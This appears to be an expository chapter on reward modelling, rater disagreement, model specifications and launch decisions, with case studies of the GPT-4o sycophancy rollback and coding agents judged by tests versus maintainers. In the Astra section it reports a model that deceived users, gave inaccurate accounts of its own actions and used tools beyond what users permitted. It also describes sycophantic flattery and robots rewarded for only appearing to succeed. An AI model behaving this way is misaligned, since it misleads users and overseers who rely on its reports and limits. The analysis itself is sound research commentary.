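Repeat ratings don't fully identify the crowd with no preference, because its 12-point difference could also come from a crowd in which half the raters pick A about 94% of the time and the other half about 46%. To tell these apart, the software has to let raters decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues propose averaging out noise, personalising answers when disagreement is stable, and asking further questions when many people can't choose.

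The rule assumes that a rater's second choice is independent of the first, apart from their stable preference. If raters remember their first choice and repeat it out of habit, a random choice can look like a stable preference. Researchers can reduce this risk by waiting before they repeat the comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases, but in only 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where the original preference was slight. A good part of the disagreement in such data may therefore come from individual raters being inconsistent, though ten people are too few to generalise from.

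Repeated ratings also can't show that a stable difference between raters comes from different aims. A rater who wrongly believes that the warning about alcohol is false will reject it every time, just as the dispatcher who was wrong about the school road vetoed it every time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how such differences affect reward models. They define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which instructions they followed, and random errors of judgment.

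In their example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions, and most of the students come from high-income families. The students vote on whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% have low incomes and value the information at 4 points, while the others find it a nuisance and value it at −0.8 points. Its average value is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, so including it does more good than harm. If each student chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, those with low incomes pick the answer with the information 98% of the time and the others 31% of the time. That answer wins only 44% of comparisons overall, so the reward model scores it lower and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

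With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers the raters compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes an answer wins against each of the others. They assume that data is unlimited, that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

Suppose the chatbot can also give answers C and D, which everyone considers worse than B. The 70% rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the 30% rank them B, C, D, A.

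- A wins 70% of votes against each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.70.
- B wins 30% against A and 100% against C and D, so its count is (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

The reward model now scores B above A, even though A wins every head-to-head vote and nobody has changed their mind. Raters who prefer A could prevent this by pretending to like B least. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), RLHF inherits known faults of Borda, such as choosing an answer that loses a head-to-head vote. In practice RLHF matches Borda less closely, because a real reward model is trained on few of the possible comparisons and must generalise across questions (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

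The rule does preserve unanimous preferences. Everyone ranks C above D, so the reward model does too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this to extract the safety preferences shared by people whose other goals differ.

Repeated questions could help the low-income students too. If a student picks the grant information 98% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula run in reverse gives a value of ln(0.98 / 0.02), or about 4 points. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must detect. One comparison each can be too few, however many people take part. Developers rarely have even this many repeats. LMArena, a website where visitors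 compare answers from two chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. The calculation also depends on people choosing less consistently when two answers are close in value. If the low-income students always picked the grant information and the others always rejected it, repeats would show that the two groups disagreed but not which group cared more.

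### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a value. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. An answer that wins and loses in ways no single score can explain receives a wide distribution.

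They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters were asked to pick the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The combined data didn't record which instruction applied, so the instruction was hidden context for the reward model. The reward model then scored a harmful answer and a safe answer to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

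| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, by low score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
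| List of scores, by low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the score it had only a 1% chance of falling below, much as the robot in Lavaland planned for the worst case. Predicting a distribution of scores did not help by itself. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, because it is helpful but dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1% score is about −7 and the refusal's is about −1.7, so the refusal ranks higher by this measure.

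The distributions also showed that something was missing from the combined data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that the answers explained. In the mean-and-deviation model, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two together. The measure doesn't identify what is missing, and a wide distribution may only mean that raters find an answer hard to judge. The researchers knew the cause here because they had combined the data themselves. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

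Later methods try to represent the different aims separately. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes several hidden groups of raters, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and lets the weight on each group depend on the question. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), all raters share a small set of scoring functions, but each has personal weights on them, like the dispatcher's weights on minutes and schools. Once the functions are fixed, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new rater's weights. But this requires knowing which choices came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without that information, a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much preferences vary.

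### What raters reward

None of these methods describes in words what the raters care about. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to extract readable features from preference data without deciding in advance what to look for.

1. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
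2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-expresses each difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method discards the description if the results don't match the feature.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

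The regression resembles the one that van Donselaar and colleagues fitted to store managers' orders, except that the researchers had to choose the product characteristics themselves. The first three steps show which preferences a dataset could reveal, without using the raters' choices. If both answers in every pair give the same warning, the votes can't show whether raters value it, just as Lavaland's training maps could not reveal a preference about lava.

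Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. The table gives some of the features they found and the change in an answer's win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
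| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that refused harmful requests, while LMArena's users voted against such refusals. Developers often mix datasets like these, and a single score then averages their conflicting preferences.

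A feature's effect can also be misread. Raters who voted against answers that mentioned sustainability were probably rejecting them for going off topic, not out of hostility to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, and 75% of those raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these votes might still learn to avoid sustainability when someone asks about it.

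The readable features captured about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave out part of what drives the raters' choices. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

On LMArena, many of the rejected refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues decided that a developer shouldn't train a model on this preference, so they reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on the safety part of a standard test, RewardBench 2, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes and 25% for guessing. The two models did not differ significantly in their other abilities. The votes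 were consistent evidence of what the raters wanted, but someone still had to decide whether to train the reward model to favor it. The same is true of the Virginia judges' greater leniency toward white defendants.

Other disagreements can be left to each user. Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's effect varied between people. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most raters disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Adjusting only the weight on this feature for each rater, using 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by about 1%. The gain is small, but a developer can personalise formatting this way without also tailoring answers to a user's politics.

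### Raters who miss what is wrong

All these methods assume that raters know what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and people approved. They rewarded the robot for the wrong behaviour even though they had the right aim.

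Lang and Forré propose attributing a rater's feedback to what the rater believed had happened. In their model,

rating = (believed strength of feature 1) × (its value) + (believed strength of feature 2) × (its value) + …

One of their examples concerns code with a security flaw that the rater overlooks. Suppose the rater values working code at +2 and a security flaw at −5, and rates three programs:

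| Program | What it contains | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Works, has a hidden flaw | Works | 2 |
| Y | Works | Works | 2 |
| Z | Works, has an obvious flaw | Works, has a flaw | −3 |

A reward model that uses the actual contents of X and Y alone will assign a flaw a value of 0, so the term for flaws is missing because of the rater's ignorance. For a model that uses the rater's beliefs, X gives no evidence about flaws, and their value could be anything, even positive, until the rater sees program Z. The rating of −3 for Z then implies that a flaw is worth −5, and the model can correctly score X at −3, although the rater gave it 2.

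A mistaken rejection works the same way. If the rater wrongly thinks a safe program has a flaw and rates it −3, a model that doesn't account for the rater's beliefs will treat safe working code as bad. A model that accounts for the mistaken belief will learn that the rater dislikes flaws, and will score the program at 2.

Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the rater's values if the rated examples are varied enough, which in practice means that the rater must notice each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time. Recovering them also requires knowing what the rater believed, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, can't be inferred from the choices alone.

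In practice, they suggest using a capable AI model's internal representation of an answer as the record of what the answer contains. The representation from an earlier version of the model, or from the same model told to think like a typical human evaluator, would stand in for what the rater noticed. The program would learn values from the second representation and apply them to the first. They call the part that imitates the rater speculative and have not tested it.

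### A thousand people and the Model Spec

Developers also write specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and disagreement can lead them to change these. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers to questions on which reasonable people might differ. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies of similar size.

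Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

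OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the automated ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher could infer more from an explanation than the automated method could. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not.

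OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, separating clarifications of existing principles from changes of principle. It adopted some, including a clarification about political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) includes both the old and new wording. OpenAI declined or deferred proposals on erotica and on political content tailored to particular audiences, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*.

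OpenAI's reasons concern effects that participants would have little cause to consider when judging one answer at a time. Tailored political messages may look harmless individually but allow mass manipulation, and participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. OpenAI may be right that the participants' rankings left something out in these cases, but it wrote the Spec and also decided which disagreements counted against the Spec.

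The exercise can't show how many of the disagreements exposed a gap in the Spec. The automated ranking was one model's interpretation of a document that OpenAI calls underspecified, so some disagreements may have arisen because the model misread it. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that many participants shared, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes but leaves out the kind of stable minority view held by the 30% who wanted the warning. It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment, so later rounds could include that check.

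### Models that disagree about a specification

Recruiting a thousand people is slow, and each can judge only a few prompts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in specifications by comparing AI models' responses. If a specification settles a question, models trained to follow it should respond alike, so a large difference suggests that the specification leaves the question open.

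They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios, and twelve leading models of the time responded to them. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value divided the models more. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

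To test whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. A majority vote of three models from different companies decided whether each response complied. If all five models respond differently and still break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

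Reading individual cases, they found different kinds of fault:

- **Contradiction.** The Spec tells models to assume good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm. For some requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, helping breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other.
- **Ambiguity.** Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Each gave a reasonable argument, but the judges found that both had failed to be objective. The Spec left it unclear what an objective answer would be.
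- **Missing detail.** A user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed all the responses, because the Spec gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

The last of these is closest to a missing term. Contradictions and ambiguities involve aims the Spec already includes, which either conflict or are stated unclearly. In the self-defence case, something most people would care about did not affect the verdict. An editor could add a sentence asking models to offer safe alternatives when they refuse.

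The judges also disagreed with each other, with each pair reaching the same verdict on between 68% and 77% of 5,000 responses. One response gave a parent a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues treat such splits as a sign that the Spec needs to be clearer, in this case about whether an omission can violate a requirement to be factual. But the disagreements also make the failure rates above less certain, since those rates depend on the judges' interpretations.

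Agreement between models doesn't show that a specification is sound. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the Spec required them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The refusals may reflect the Spec's accuracy requirement, which conflicts with that principle. A search for disagreement between models would have missed this case. Experts who share a mistake posed the same problem for the child-abuse hotline. Models from one company are especially likely to share habits because they have similar training.

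Zhang and colleagues did not rewrite the Spec or test whether a new version made the models' responses more consistent. Even if a new version had done so, that would not show that people preferred the new behaviour. A developer could find scenarios where the models' responses differ, ask people to rank those responses, and repeat some of the rankings a few days later.

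## Testers who doubted a GPT-4o update

Chatbot raters usually judge one answer at a time, but a company's own testers can object to a whole model before its release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was slightly wrong with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, but didn't identify the problem. OpenAI launched the update because its measurements looked good, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

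The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of giving them a good answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their responses. If a user planned to spend their savings on a shop that sells only left-handed scissors, a sycophantic chatbot would call the plan brilliant instead of asking how many customers the shop could expect. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two reviews, reports that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

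### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. Its staff often test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into an update. Training includes reinforcement learning, which scores answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it.

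The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

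A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the training software scores an answer by

score = a × (primary signal) + b × (user feedback)

A frank answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from user feedback, and a flattering answer gets 6 and 8.

| Version of the training | a | b | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| User feedback added | 1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
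| Primary signal weakened | 0.7 | 0 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The frank answer wins after either change alone but loses after both. Even this narrow reversal could noticeably change how the trained model behaves.

OpenAI already had the aim of avoiding sycophancy, which its Model Spec discouraged. The trouble was that a thumbs-up is a proxy that records whether a user liked an answer at the time, and people often like to hear that they are right. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first review, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

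### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI checked each update in several ways before launch. It ran offline evaluations, which were sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks".

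The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of the process. The hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

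OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

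OpenAI had many favourable results, but few were relevant to the testers' concern, so they were weaker evidence against the testers than they looked. If a sycophantic model and a sound one are equally likely to pass a mathematics test, a pass doesn't change the odds that the model is sycophantic. A good result in the A/B test may even have supported the testers' concern, because the test counted the same kind of ratings that the update had used as a reward. Suppose a sycophantic update has a 90% chance of pleasing users in such a test and a sound update has a 60% chance. A good result then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.5.

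### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, and Wccftech describes it as answering every prompt with robotic praise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that the last couple of updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

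The users in the A/B test and those who complained came from the same public but gave different kinds of evidence. Users who wrote that the chatbot praises everything described the fault, which a thumbs-up can't do because it could mean that an answer was useful or just pleasant. Doctors' typed comments on hospital alerts were more informative than menu choices for the same reason.

Restoring the old model removed the new behaviour but did not fix the process that had produced it. Some sycophancy may also have remained, since Altman blamed more than one update. OpenAI described the restored version only as having "more balanced behavior".

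### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first review, OpenAI mostly proposed changes to the model. It would adjust its training techniques and system prompts to make the model less sycophantic, and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, because a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

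Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than a single rating, because someone who loses money on a bad plan may later resent the chatbot that praised it. It is still a proxy, though, since a person could enjoy flattery for years, and a choice of personalities would let them ask for it.

The second review concentrated on how the company decides to launch a model. OpenAI made several commitments:

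- It would add evaluations for sycophancy to the deployment process.
- Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems could each block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking on the strength of indirect measurements or people's judgment, even if an A/B test looked good.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some users could volunteer for an "alpha" phase and give direct feedback before launch.
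- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.

An evaluation for sycophancy can catch this fault if it returns, but it won't reveal faults that nobody has thought to measure. The promised changes, giving testers more weight and letting volunteers try a model early, are more useful for finding those faults because nobody has to know in advance what to look for.

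The promise to let behavioural problems block a launch is the easiest to track. In May 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to measure progress than to stop a launch. By September 2026, its safety overview for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means whether a model does what people intend. A poor result could now stop a model before OpenAI's own staff began using it.

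OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, has sections on hallucinations, obeying restrictions and avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The health chapter includes mental-health tests with simulated users, which cover one of the dangers OpenAI had linked to sycophancy. No heading in the chapters on hallucinations and alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another name, but sycophancy is less prominent in the headings than deception.

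It is harder to tell whether testers' impressions now count for more. A company can publish a test and its passing score, but outsiders can't see how much weight managers give to a tester's remark that a model feels wrong.

### A veto that OpenAI upheld

OpenAI made the opposite decision about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September 2026 that the company was scrapping the model's planned October release because its researchers had raised concerns during testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision that day.

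The researchers could say what was wrong. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment testing. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done. It also had problems with "scope authorization", or staying within what a user has permitted. It continued tasks without asking and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

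OpenAI had reasons to release this model too. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. That ability makes the two faults more serious, because a person who supervises a model less closely relies more on its reports and on it to stop and ask.

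OpenAI had already written down both aims and built tests for them. The system card it published for GPT-6 Astra earlier that month includes tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users about its coding work, so the people who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra could point to a standard that the model had failed. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy in 2025 too, but the launch process had no test for it. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had only an impression, while the results of the existing tests were good.

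These two cases don't prove that the promises of 2025 led to the decision of 2026. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During that pause, it strengthened its alignment training and thresholds, which may have mattered more than the promises. A model that misreports its own actions is also a more obvious danger than one whose tone seems odd, so managers might have stopped it in 2025 too.

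In both cases, the company that wanted to sell the model also set the standard and decided whether an objection was good enough. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, welcomes the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. An outside body could check a failed test more easily than a tester's unease, so giving it the decision would not by itself help testers like those who doubted GPT-4o.

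### How much weight to give a vague doubt

The first person to notice that an objective lacks something usually has no measurement to cite, because nobody has built one. A company that stops a launch only when a test fails will therefore tend to overrule the objections that could reveal what its tests leave out. This is a reason to take an experienced tester's doubt seriously even when the tester can't explain it.

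There are also good reasons not to let every such doubt block an update. "Slightly off" could mean that the model is flattering people, or only that its style is unfamiliar. Testers who have spent months with one version may dislike any change, and their taste may differ from users'. OpenAI concluded that the testers were "hinting at something important" after it knew what had gone wrong. Some of them had been thinking about tone and style, and OpenAI doesn't establish that they were reacting to the sycophancy.

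A doubt like this is stronger evidence if testers rarely doubt models that turn out to be fine. Neither of OpenAI's reviews gives the rate of such false alarms, or the number of earlier doubts that proved right. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers doubt 80% of the faulty updates and 40% of the sound ones. If OpenAI held back every update they doubted, it would stop 8 faulty updates and 36 sound ones, so only about 18% of the doubts would be right.

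That could still be worthwhile. By the reasoning that sets a judge's threshold for releasing a defendant, the company should hold an update back if launching a faulty one would do more than 36 / 8 = 4.5 times as much harm as needlessly withholding a sound one. That might be true for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rates, and five major updates to GPT-4o would have been too few to estimate them, even if OpenAI had recorded every doubt.

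A company can also delay a launch briefly to find out what the testers noticed. In the example, their unease raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 18%, which would justify a few days' work even if it didn't justify cancelling the update. The testers could pick out the conversations that felt wrong, and staff could run the same prompts on the old model. Other people could then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and write down how they differed. If they kept writing that one model agreed with everything, the company would know which evaluation to build before launch.

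## Developers who reject or correct a coding agent's work

Programmers who refuse a change to a software project usually give a reason, unlike the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update but couldn't say what was wrong with it. Those reasons make it easier to see what an objective left out. Increasingly, the changes come from coding agents, language models that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. An agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and a maintainer responsible for the project decides whether to merge it.

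### What automated tests leave out

The usual objective for a coding agent is to pass automated tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the project and compares the result with the right answer. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 tasks from real open-source projects. The agent receives the code as it stood before a fix and a description of the problem. As the research group Epoch AI explains, the grader then runs two sets of tests on the agent's change. One set failed before the fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. The result is a simple objective:

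score = 1 if every test passes, and 0 otherwise

Developers also train models on scores like this, because a computer can calculate them quickly and without human review.

Suppose one agent fixes a bug in four clear lines, and another fixes it by copying 200 lines from elsewhere in the project. Both changes pass the tests, so both score 1. The objective doesn't measure whether the next programmer can understand the code or will have to correct the same mistake in two places.

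OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can also reject good work, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change. For example, a valid solution could fail because it words an error message differently.

### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared a coding agent's test results with human review. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

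| Fault | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 50% | 64% |

Apart from faults in the main function, problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed. Passing the tests therefore seems to reveal little about the other things reviewers care about, although the comparison includes only four passing changes. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair those four, a third of the time the original work took.

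Private information probably doesn't explain these faults. Both projects document their standards and hold discussions in public, and METR checked that the tasks required no inside knowledge. But the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) addressed the first of these weaknesses by recruiting four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the earlier study's passing changes.

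The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had actually merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from maintainers.

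The 68% also shows how much a single refusal can depend on the reviewer. The maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90% ready to merge, so many of the refusals probably concerned finishing touches that programmers disagree about.

METR asked for the main reason behind each refusal and offered three options: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only poor quality clearly points to a term missing from the objective. The tests are already meant to check whether a change solves the problem and leaves other code working, so a refusal on either of those grounds means the tests badly measured something already in the objective. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the refusals were for such functional errors. Better tests can address those, but code that works and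 is hard to maintain needs a different kind of criterion.

The distinction also matters for judging progress between models. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. Each model had only one attempt, while human programmers revise their work after feedback. METR expects better instructions to resolve many of the remaining problems, and models newer than those it tested may also do better.

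### Turning maintainers' objections into criteria

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 maintainers to write tasks from their own projects and spell out what an acceptable solution requires. Each task took more than 40 hours.

Maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose correct behaviour (weight 4) and leaving unrelated files alone (weight 2) are blockers, while readability (weight 3) and consistent naming (weight 1) are not. A change that fails only on readability scores 7 out of 10, but one that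 fails only because it alters unrelated files scores 0. A blocker is therefore a hard constraint, like a dispatcher's rule never to send a van past a school, while failing a non-blocker only lowers the score in proportion to its weight.

The benchmark uses several methods to check things that ordinary tests miss:

- It runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code. If they pass there, they don't detect the fault and are useless.
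- It limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add.
- A language model reads the change and judges it against a criterion in plain English.
- Another program adapts the reference tests to the names and wording the agent chose, so that a valid solution doesn't fail for superficial reasons.

One task shows a missing term especially clearly. The agent must write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's current output can't detect the problem. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will move. The maintainer wants to save that programmer time, and the benchmark makes correct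 use of the function a blocker.

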